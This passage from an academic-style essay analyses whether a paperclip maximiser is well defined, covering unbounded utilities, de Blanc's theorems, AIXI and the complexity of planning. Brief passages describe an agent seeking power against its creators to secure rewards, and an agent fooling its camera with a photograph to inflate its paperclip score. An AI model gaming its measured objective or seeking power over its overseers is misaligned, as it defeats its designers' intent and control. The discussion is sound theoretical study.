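If utilities can be negative, the expected value may be undefined rather than infinite. Suppose the odd-numbered hypotheses predict a gain of 3<sup>*n*</sup> and the even-numbered ones a loss of 3<sup>*n*</sup>. The running total goes from 1.5 to −0.75, then to 2.63 and −2.44, swinging more widely each time. In other cases the total depends on the order in which the hypotheses are added. The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … approaches 0.69, but taking two positive terms for every negative one makes it approach 1.04. If the hypotheses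 have no natural order, there is no reason to choose one of these numbers over the other as the expected value.

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) suggests giving these sums more precise values using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large ones. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. If the agent adds up the values under its hypotheses this way, doubling the paperclips under each one exactly doubles the action's value. But some sums remain indeterminate. Whether 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is positive or negative depends on an arbitrary choice in how the hyperreals are constructed. The method also doesn't provide a best number to name, since there is no largest hyperreal either.

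Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on calculating expected values. In a version with paperclips, a lottery offers prizes of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Each prize is then replaced with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. The agent prefers every replacement (for example, it prefers an even chance of 3 paperclips to 1 for certain), so it seems that it must prefer the new lottery. But the new lottery has the same prizes and probabilities as the old one, so the agent would have to prefer the lottery to itself. To avoid this, one must deny either that prizes can keep getting better in this way or that improving every prize improves a lottery.

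### De Blanc's theorems

A designer might hope that an agent would rarely meet such gambles. The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that some very open-minded agents meet them whenever they consider doing something new. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, assumes the following:

- The environment is an unknown function that turns each whole-number input into a whole-number output. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and knows the results.
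- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits those results. A function is computable if some program can calculate it.
- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability. There is also a computable rule that takes the number of a program on a standard list and gives a positive lower bound on the probability of the function it calculates.
- Utility depends on the output, and its absolute value is never less than that of some computable function that is itself unbounded.

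Under these conditions, the expected utility of any untried input does not converge. We can treat the paperclip maximiser's actions as inputs and the numbers of paperclips as outputs. If its utility is the number of paperclips, no untried action has a finite expected value. More generally, de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

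The result holds because a short program can output an enormous number. Suppose each character in a program takes eight bits, and each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability. Changing "10^10" to "10^10^10" adds three characters, which divides the probability by about 17 million but increases the number of paperclips from ten billion to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

For the proof, let B(*j*) be the largest number that any of the first *j* programs outputs when given the untried input, ignoring programs that never finish. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Otherwise, some computable function *f* would be at least as large as B from some point on. Someone could then write a program past that point that finds its own position *j* on the list and outputs a number larger than *f*(*j*), which is a contradiction.

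For each *j*, de Blanc then constructs a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has observed but predicts a utility of at least B(*j*) in absolute value for the new input. The probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable lower bound, and B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. Each time it does, the hypothesis's probability multiplied by its utility is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge. Collecting more evidence doesn't help, because the construction works for any finite set of observations.

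*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to policies for an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The agent again gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound, but its utility function now depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. The theorem requires this function to be "computably unbounded from above", which means that for any level of utility, a program can find a beginning of a sequence that guarantees utility above that level, however the sequence continues. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined, and it is always undefined if the utility function is also computably unbounded from below.

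De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or its utility function could be bounded, uncomputable or about something other than its perceptions. A paperclip maximiser's utility depends on paperclips rather than its perceptions of them, so the 2009 theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. But the 2007 theorem still applies if the agent's hypotheses predict the number of paperclips directly.

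In the discussion of Christiano's post, one reader argued that unbounded utility is acceptable if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. This is mathematically correct. If the agent gets 3<sup>*n*</sup> paperclips with probability 3 × 4<sup>−*n*</sup> for each positive integer *n*, the expected number is 9, although there is no limit on how many it might get. De Blanc's conditions rule out probabilities that shrink so quickly, so the agent would have to give some computable hypotheses no weight, or give up the computable lower bound. Another reader suggested that physics may allow only finitely many outcomes. This would solve the problem only if the agent gave no probability to theories of physics without such a limit.

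### The price of each repair

The simplest repair is a bounded utility function, which makes every expected value finite. Suppose the utility of *n* paperclips is *n* / (*n* + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. When the numbers are small, utility is almost proportional to the number of paperclips, so the agent would give up a certain 1,000 for a just over 50 per cent chance of 2,000. When the numbers are large, it is much less willing to take risks. The table gives the greatest risk of ending up with nothing that it would accept for a chance at an arbitrarily large number of paperclips.

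| Paperclips it could have for certain | Their utility | Risk it would accept (just under) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 99 million | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 999 million | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 999,999 million | 0.999999 | 1 in a million |

This agent would refuse to trade 999 million paperclips for a 99.8 per cent chance of 10<sup>80</sup>, whereas an agent that simply counts paperclips would accept a chance of one in 10<sup>70</sup>. Near the ceiling, the first agent cares more about being sure of having a lot of paperclips than about having as many as possible.

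This function still doesn't give the agent a best number to name, since a larger number always has slightly more utility. With a hard cap at a million, all numbers from a million up have the same utility, so any of them is a best answer, but the agent no longer cares about making more than a million. The choice of cap can also determine what the agent does, even if the cap is set very high to try to preserve the original goal. The gamble with 3<sup>*n*</sup> paperclips has an expected utility of about 228 with a cap of 59,049 and about 13,300 with a cap of about 3.5 billion.

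Designers can instead discount the future, so that later paperclips count for less. At 1 per cent a year, a paperclip made in a hundred years counts for about 0.37, and one made in a thousand years for about 0.00004, so the agent would rather have one paperclip today than 20,000 in a thousand years. Discounting works only if there is a limit on how much the agent can get at each step, or at least on how fast that amount grows. If next year's output could be 3<sup>*n*</sup> paperclips with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, the expected output is infinite, and multiplying it by 0.99 leaves it infinite. AIXI avoids the problem in its standard form because its rewards come from a finite set and its discount weights have a finite total.

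A finite horizon, which makes the agent count only the paperclips that exist by some deadline, has similar limits. It prevents endless waiting, since in Wyeth and Hutter's example the agent would claim its reward at the last step. But the expected number of paperclips by the deadline must still be finite. The agent also ignores what happens afterwards, so it would wreck its factory to make one more paperclip in time.

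The agent might also ignore very small probabilities. If it ignores hypotheses with probabilities below one in a thousand, the 3<sup>*n*</sup> gamble is worth about 112 paperclips, but with a threshold of one in a million it is worth about 6,650. The amount the agent would give up for the gamble then depends mostly on the threshold, and nothing about paperclips helps the designer choose one. A deeper problem, described by Beckstead and Thomas (2023) in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, is that the agent's choice can depend on how finely it describes the possibilities. Anyone can divide an outcome into many slightly different versions, each with a probability below the threshold. They consider a better version of the rule, which ignores the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range except to break ties. Even under this rule, saving one life with a probability just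 above the threshold is at least as good as saving any number of lives with a probability just below it.

### Timid and reckless agents

Beckstead and Thomas argue that the difficulty goes beyond the formula for expected value. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1 per cent. Every swap seems worth making, but after 50,000 swaps the person has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of living another 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, and will almost certainly die that night.

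Every ranking of such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. A *timid* ranking sometimes lets an agent turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a slight fall in its probability. A *reckless* ranking always places a tiny chance of some sufficiently large prize above a guaranteed smaller prize, however good the smaller prize is and however tiny the chance. The third feature is a violation of transitivity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. An agent that maximises expected value is timid if its utility function is bounded and reckless if it is unbounded.

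A timid agent's choices can depend on things it can't affect. Suppose the agent with utility *n* / (*n* + 1,000,000) can make a million paperclips for certain, or take a 60 per cent chance of making three million. If there are no other paperclips, it chooses the certain million, which has an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.45 for the gamble. If nine million already exist in a distant galaxy, it takes the gamble, which then has an expected utility of 0.914, compared with 0.909 for the certain million. The agent would therefore have to find out how many paperclips exist in distant galaxies before deciding what to do in its own factory.

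Reckless agents are liable to become obsessed with infinite prizes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could create an extremely good but finite utopia, and are very confident, though not certain, that nobody can achieve anything infinitely good. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to achieve it, and keep going as the search became more and more hopeless. An unbounded paperclip maximiser could similarly neglect its factory to look for a way to make infinitely many paperclips.

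Philosophers disagree about which of these unwelcome conclusions to accept. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defends preferring a tiny chance of enormous value. He argues that anyone who rejects this preference must let their rankings of options depend on remote events, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, and must turn down attractive trade-offs. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, holds that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but excludes the most sweeping versions of both views. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that our intuitions about such enormous numbers may be unreliable.

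This debate is about how people ought to rank gambles. A designer who only wants a coherent agent has an easier task. A timid paperclip maximiser has odd but consistent preferences, and a reckless one has problems only when it must compare gambles like the St Petersburg game.

### Which versions are well defined

"Make as many paperclips as possible" is well defined if the agent has finitely many policies and each has a finite expected number of paperclips. If the agent can act forever, and so has infinitely many policies, a best policy still exists if the utility function is continuous and there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. This holds even if the agent considers every computable environment, because a continuous function is always bounded in that setting. If the function is bounded but not continuous, there may be no best policy, but the agent can always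 find one within any chosen margin of the best achievable value.

Maximising expected paperclips is not a well-defined goal for an agent that values every additional paperclip equally, sets no limit on their number, and meets de Blanc's conditions. Such an agent can still rank 200 paperclips above 100, but it can't use the expected value formula to choose between untried actions. A designer who wants a paperclip maximiser that considers all computable possibilities therefore has to choose a ceiling, a discount or some other limit as part of its goal.

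## What would a complete specification look like, given unlimited computing power?

Even with unlimited computing power, building the agent would require an exact definition of the problem it has to solve. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because a computer could check every possible game, but would not help anyone build a machine that drives a car or survives in nature, because nobody has defined those problems exactly. His proposed definition is AIXI, which he introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI considers every computable possibility and chooses by expected value, but the value it maximises is reward, a number it receives as part of its input. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to a perfect rolling sphere in physics, an unrealistic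 case that students have to understand before they can understand more complicated ones.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

At each step *t*, the agent performs an action a<sub>t</sub>, and the environment responds with a percept e<sub>t</sub>, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward r<sub>t</sub>. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Hutter expects that people will eventually provide the rewards, to teach the agent what is good and what is wrong.

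*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes finitely many actions and percepts and bounded, discounted rewards to guarantee that a best policy exists. The simplest horizon is finite, with a last step *m*. Hutter calls the choice of horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model.

### A weight for every computable environment

AIXI has to plan without knowing its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each hypothesis about the environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

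Under an idea Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, a program of length ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. The weight equals the chance of getting exactly that program by choosing each of its bits with a fair coin toss. These weights, called the universal prior, are a precise form of Occam's razor because simpler explanations start with more weight.

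The agent then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If *h* is the history so far, and ν(*h*) is the probability that environment ν gives to the percepts in *h* when the agent takes the actions in *h*, the new weight is

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(h)}$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the actual percepts a higher probability than the others did on average. If it gave zero probability to something the agent has seen, its weight falls to zero.

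### The formula

With a last step *m*, AIXI's action at step *t* is

$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- ℓ(p) is the length of program *p* in bits, so 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup> is its starting weight.
- U is the universal machine. The condition under the last sum means that *p*, given all the actions from step 1 to step *m*, outputs all the percepts from step 1 to step *m*. The sum adds up the weights of the programs that do so.
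- r<sub>t</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub> is the total reward from now until the last step.
- Each sum over a percept *e* averages over what the agent might see next, and each "max" picks the best action at that point.

The formula performs Bayesian updating without a separate term for it. The percepts before step *t* have already happened, so any program that fails to reproduce them drops out of the last sum. Dividing the remaining weights by their total would turn them into probabilities, but that total is the same whatever the agent does next, so it can't affect the choice.

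Like a chess program, AIXI looks ahead by picking its own best action at each turn, but it averages over the environment's possible replies instead of picking an opponent's best reply. With two actions and two possible percepts at each step, looking ahead ten steps means comparing over a million sequences, and for each one AIXI has to add up the weights of infinitely many programs.

### A button that may be broken

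Suppose only two environments are left, Working and Broken. Action *a* gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Action *b* presses a button, which always gives a reward of 1 in Working and 0 in Broken. The program for Broken is one bit shorter, so Broken has twice the weight, 2/3 compared with 1/3 for Working.

With one step left, pressing the button has an expected reward of 1/3, so the agent chooses *a*. With three steps left, the agent can press the button once and then choose its next action based on the result. If the button works, the agent keeps pressing and collects 3 in total. If not, it switches to *a* and collects 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The expected total is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.67, compared with 1.5 for starting with *a*.

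| Steps left | Best expected total starting with *a* | Best expected total starting with *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 6.17 | 6.33 |

The agent explores because it has enough time left to use what it learns. It has no separate drive to explore. The alternation of maxima and averages also matters, because pressing the button is worthwhile only if later actions can depend on the result. If the agent had to commit to all three actions in advance, its best plan would be *a*, *a*, *a*, which is worth 1.5, compared with 1.33 for *b*, *a*, *a* and 1 for *b*, *b*, *b*.

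One press is enough here to tell Working from Broken, but evidence is often weaker. If the button gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 80 per cent in Working and 20 per cent in Broken, receiving that reward once would raise the weight of Working from 1/3 to 2/3 and the expected reward of another press from 0.4 to 0.6.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, contrasts this kind of exploration with the bonuses some designers add to reward an agent for finding anything new. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough. This doesn't guarantee that it explores enough.

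### In what sense AIXI is optimal

No agent can do well in every environment. Hutter gives an example with two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and action 0 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other, the actions have the opposite effects. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in may end up in hell after its first move, and it can't use what it learns from the mistake.

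AIXI is optimal only on average, and other agents can do better in particular environments. As Genewein and colleagues explain, no other agent has a higher expected total reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This follows from AIXI's definition, because it always takes the action that is best by this average. The Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence, uses the same weighted average, so AIXI gets the top score by definition.

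The guarantees for prediction are stronger. If a 500-bit program generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones, a predictor that uses Solomonoff's weights will make at most some fixed multiple of 500 mistakes over the whole sequence. AIXI also learns to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will bring, but it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't try.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. For any policy and any rival that acts differently at some point, there is a computable environment that from then on always gives a reward of 1 to an agent that followed the policy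 at that point, and 0 to one that followed the rival.

### Priors that make AIXI foolish

The weights depend on the choice of universal machine, because a program can be short on one machine and long on another. This makes little difference to prediction, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes the limit on the number of mistakes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts has no similar guarantee.

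The main example is called a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can construct a universal prior that gives 99 per cent of the weight to an environment with a trap. This environment behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted average of all environments as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent does anything else. The other 1 per cent goes to the ordinary average, so every computable environment still has some weight.

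On a scale from 0 to 1, this agent expects acting to be worth less than 0.01, so it will do nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to be worth more than that. Experience can't correct it, because the trap and the ordinary average predict the same percepts until the agent acts. A prior like this can make AIXI do worse than chance. If the task is to predict zeros and ones, and the prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third digit right, AIXI will score 1/3, while tossing a coin would score 1/2.

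If the agent has a finite lifetime, another choice of machine makes it indifferent between all policies. This machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the environment, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does. The choice of machine also affects the Legg–Hutter score. A policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can under some universal priors, and an AIXI that uses one prior can score close to the minimum under another. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

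One remedy would be to allow only natural machines, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. A designer could require short translation programs to and from some reference machine, but would then have to choose the reference machine. This test also might not exclude dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter's bounds imply that programs for the ordinary machine need at most seven extra bits to run on the machine behind the 99 per cent prior. The translation program in the other direction is also fairly short if the favoured policy is simple.

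Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. On average over time, its performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. But to do this, it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent learning from reward, because its hypotheses are so general. It also acknowledges that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. These examples show that considering every computable environment isn't enough to make an agent intelligent, although nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident. The designer also has to choose a sensible prior, and the theory doesn't identify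 one.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

No computer can run AIXI, whichever universal machine defines it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's actions. Then a computable environment could run a copy of that program, giving a reward of 0 while the agent's actions match the copy's and 1 forever after they first differ. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. Because AIXI gives this environment some positive weight from the start, a different action would eventually have a higher expected reward. AIXI would then have to depart from its own policy, which is impossible.

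A function that no program can compute exactly may still be limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that gets as close as we like to the right answer, even if nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. They show that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it, is not limit computable, so it can't be approximated by finite computation.

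They identify two obstacles, the first of which is that actions can tie. With two steps left in the button example, both actions are worth exactly 1. This is easy to check with simple fractions, but AIXI's values are sums over infinitely many programs, which a computer can only approximate. If two actions have the same value, the one with the higher approximate value might keep changing, however long the computer runs.

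The other obstacle is that an environment may end. Some programs stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. With an infinite horizon, Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original definition assigns the second action a higher value.

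Two changes to the agent remove both obstacles with little loss. The agent can accept any policy whose value is within a small margin of the best, and it can count every reward it receives, whether or not the environment later ends. Leike and Hutter prove that a version of AIXI with these changes is limit computable. The margin can shrink towards zero over time.

### A version with limits on time and length

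A program that approaches the right action in the limit might take any amount of time to get there. Hutter's AIXItl, by contrast, has a fixed limit on its computation. The designer chooses a maximum length *l* for programs, a maximum time *t* for each program in each cycle, and a maximum length for proofs. The agent then works as follows:

1. Before its first action, it generates every possible proof up to the maximum length. It looks for proofs that a given program never overestimates the reward it can expect, and keeps the programs that pass.
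2. It discards any program longer than *l*.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for time *t*. Each program proposes an action and claims an expected reward. A program that runs out of time gets a claim of 0.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

The proofs are necessary because otherwise AIXItl could select a program that overstates its expected reward. Hutter proves that AIXItl always claims at least as much expected reward as any program that is within the size and speed limits and has a short enough proof. Roughly, if a program within those limits could act intelligently and justify its choices, AIXItl would do at least as well.

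The time for each cycle is proportional to *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>. If *l* is only 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, there are around 10<sup>30</sup> possible programs. A computer that ran a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years for one cycle. The search for proofs takes even longer, but the agent does it only once.

AIXItl can also miss a program that chooses well but has no short proof that its claims are sound. Control can pass from one program to another mid-plan, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's game of chess. He admits that he seems to have moved the problem of AI to a different level, but argues that reducing it to "(mere) computational questions" is progress. That is fair as a claim about definitions, but the computational questions are enormous, and practical approximations have to give up most of AIXI's generality.

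### From rewards to utility functions

The designer can influence AIXI's goal only by deciding when it gets rewards. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that AIXI would seek power to secure its rewards, whatever form they took, even if that harmed its creators. They therefore extend the theory to agents with other goals by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function, which gives a number to each possible history of actions and percepts. The environment then no longer has to provide rewards.

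In the formula with a last step *m*, this replaces the total r<sub>t</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub> with u(a<sub>1</sub>e<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>e<sub>m</sub>) and changes nothing else. With an infinite horizon, a best policy still exists if u is continuous.

A designer also has to decide what a history is worth if it ends early. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step *t* counts for 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. The policies of always choosing the same action then have these values:

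- action 1: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1
- action 2: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

If the end of the interaction means death and nothing comes after it, the agent does better with the safe action. But Wyeth and Hutter see no strong reason to interpret it this way. When a program stops making predictions, it may only mean that the program has nothing to predict, and the world may go on. On this view, the missing probability represents ignorance about what happens next.

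A cautious rule assumes the worst of the possible continuations. Every reward in the perilous environment is 1 or 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Under this rule, always choosing action 2 has a value of 4/3, while always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. The two interpretations therefore favour different actions, although the agent has the same evidence and the same preferences between complete histories. For a paperclip maximiser, neither interpretation is obviously right. Its paperclips might last for centuries after it stopped working, so the end of its history should not count as the end of its paperclips.

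### Why a history is not the world

Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions cover a huge range of goals, but they all take only the history of what the agent does and perceives as input. Suppose a designer wants paperclips and uses a function that counts the paperclips in the agent's camera images. The agent could make 100 paperclips and look at them, for a score of 100, or hold a photograph of 1,000 paperclips in front of the camera, for a score of 1,000. It would choose the photograph because that history has the higher score. It could do so knowing that the paperclips weren't real, since the programs with the most weight would predict what happens when it turns the photograph over.

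A better function could penalise histories in which the agent picks up photographs, but this would not solve the general problem, because two different worlds can produce exactly the same history. One might have a full warehouse and the other a perfect fake. Any function of the history must give both worlds the same utility, even though they contain different numbers of paperclips.

In principle, a function of the history could still lead to the right choices if it gave, for each history, the expected number of paperclips across all the environments that fit that history. An agent that maximised the average of this function would maximise the expected number of paperclips, provided the numbers were finite. But to write this function, the designer would need a rule for counting the paperclips in any environment, including environments described by programs nobody has seen. AIXI's definition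 provides no such rule, and finding one is like the problem of locating diamonds in an unfamiliar model of the world.

Some universal agents have no model of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that assigns weights to different ways of predicting its future rewards, rather than to different environments. It can learn which actions bring rewards without representing their other effects. A designer who wanted it to make paperclips would have to reward it for making them, because it makes no other predictions that could be used to specify a new goal.

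### What this proves about paperclip maximisers

AIXI and its extensions strongly support the claim that an agent can be coherent and specifiable for one class of goals. If the goal is to maximise reward, or any continuous function of the history, a formula can specify the whole agent, including how it learns and plans. The goal is one term of that formula, and replacing it leaves the learning rule unchanged. Anyone who thinks that great intelligence forces an agent to adopt a particular goal has to explain why AIXI is an exception. They could argue that AIXI is intelligent only with a suitable prior, or that agents with limited resources are different. Christiano's remark that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal is compatible with the second reply.

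The specification is incomplete for a paperclip maximiser because it has no rule for counting paperclips in the world. It also treats the agent as separate from its environment. AIXI considers only computable environments, and none of them can contain AIXI because it isn't computable.

AIXI also provides little evidence that anyone could build such an agent. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AIXI may be like thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for building a modern combustion engine. The comparison is apt, but it may overstate how useful AIXI is to engineers. Thermodynamics shows that an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, so engineers can calculate how far an engine falls short of that limit. No one can make the same calculation for an AI system, because the Legg–Hutter score isn't computable either.

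Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large model trained to predict text from the internet could be a rough, limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, and that designers could add planning to it, as AIXI does. They think this is some reason to believe that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also note that the theory of universal AI is arguably not the main influence on modern AI development.

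## How much of the search can real computers carry out?

No computer can run AIXI, and even a smaller version of the same search quickly becomes too large. Suppose someone gives the paperclip agent a perfect world model, so that it only has to plan. At each step it can take any of 10 actions, and then it sees one of 10 possible observations. Every step multiplies the number of possible histories by 100, so looking 20 steps ahead means considering 100<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>40</sup>, histories. A computer that examined a billion billion histories a second would need about 300 trillion years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

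More computing power would extend the search by only a few steps. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of that growth would let the agent look 25 steps ahead instead of 20. The finished policy would also be too long to store, because it needs an action for every sequence of observations, or about 11 billion billion entries for 20 steps.

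### What planning costs in the worst case

If the agent can always see the complete state of the world, the problem is a Markov decision process, and much of this work is repetition. Histories that lead to the same state have the same future, so the agent can treat them as one. It finds the best action in each state with one step left, uses those results to find the best action with two steps left, and so on. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, this takes about 200 million multiplications, which a laptop can do easily.

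In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees only a noisy sign of the state. A paperclip agent might hear a machine rattle without knowing whether a bearing has worn out. Its best action could depend on its whole history, including every rattle it has heard and every repair it has tried. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes two difficulties. First, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, which researchers call the curse of history. Second, if the agent instead tracks its belief, the probability of each state given its history, it has to divide the possible beliefs into a fine grid to plan with them, and the size of this grid also grows exponentially.

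Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis made the comparison precise in 1987, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. Their results use three classes of problem:

- P: a program can solve the problem in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP: a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a program can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

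A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. For example, a fast method for an NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning is P-complete when the agent sees the state, NP-complete when it sees nothing, and PSPACE-complete when it sees part of the state. They also showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely could not follow an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while acting.

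Settling for a slightly worse policy doesn't help in general either. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reports that later researchers proved that even finding the best achievable value to within a fixed margin is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

All of this assumes that the model lists every state. A factory described by 300 yes-or-no facts has 2<sup>300</sup> states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a practical model has to describe them compactly. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk give a small example in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* with two facts, whether there is a moat in the sand and whether there is a castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. With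 two actions left, it is better to try building twice, which succeeds with probability 7/16, than to dig and then build, which succeeds with probability 3/8.

Such calculations become hard when there are many facts, even for a plan that is already written down. Littman and his co-authors prove that evaluating a fixed sequence of actions exactly is complete for PP, a class of problems closely related to counting solutions. Simple actions don't make planning easy either. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that planning remains NP-complete even in cases where each action has only one precondition and one effect.

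Littman proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (1997) that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXPTIME-complete for compactly described problems. EXPTIME contains every problem that a program can solve in exponential time, and mathematicians have proved that some of them are not in P. If the plan can take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

| Planning problem | Classification | Is there a polynomial-time method for every case? |
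|---|---|---|
| States listed, agent sees the state | P-complete | Yes |
| States listed, agent sees nothing | NP-complete | No, unless P = NP |
| States listed, agent sees part of the state, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | No, unless P = PSPACE |
| States described compactly, agent sees the state | EXPTIME-complete | No |
| Agent sees part of the state, unlimited number of steps | Undecidable | No, and there is no slower method either |

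The classifications are theorems, but nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) therefore distinguishes "probably intractable" problems from provably intractable ones. Planning for a team of machines that share a goal but each see something different is also provably intractable. No polynomial-time method can find the best joint policy in every case, even when all the states are listed.

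No program can correctly decide in every case whether some policy is worth at least a given amount, even when later rewards count for less. An approximate answer may be enough, though. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and each step's delay reduces its value by 10 per cent. The rewards after the first 66 steps are then worth less than 0.01 in total, so the agent can ignore them and solve a finite problem. This approach relies on the discount. If the agent wants the highest probability of eventual success, with no discount and no deadline, even the approximate problem is undecidable.

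### Worlds that are easier to plan in

A worst-case result rules out a method that works on every problem, including problems nobody would ever meet. Golowich and his co-authors point out that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's simpler proof, which shows NP-hardness, uses problems in which the agent receives no information about the hidden state. In a factory, working sensors would give the agent some information about that state.

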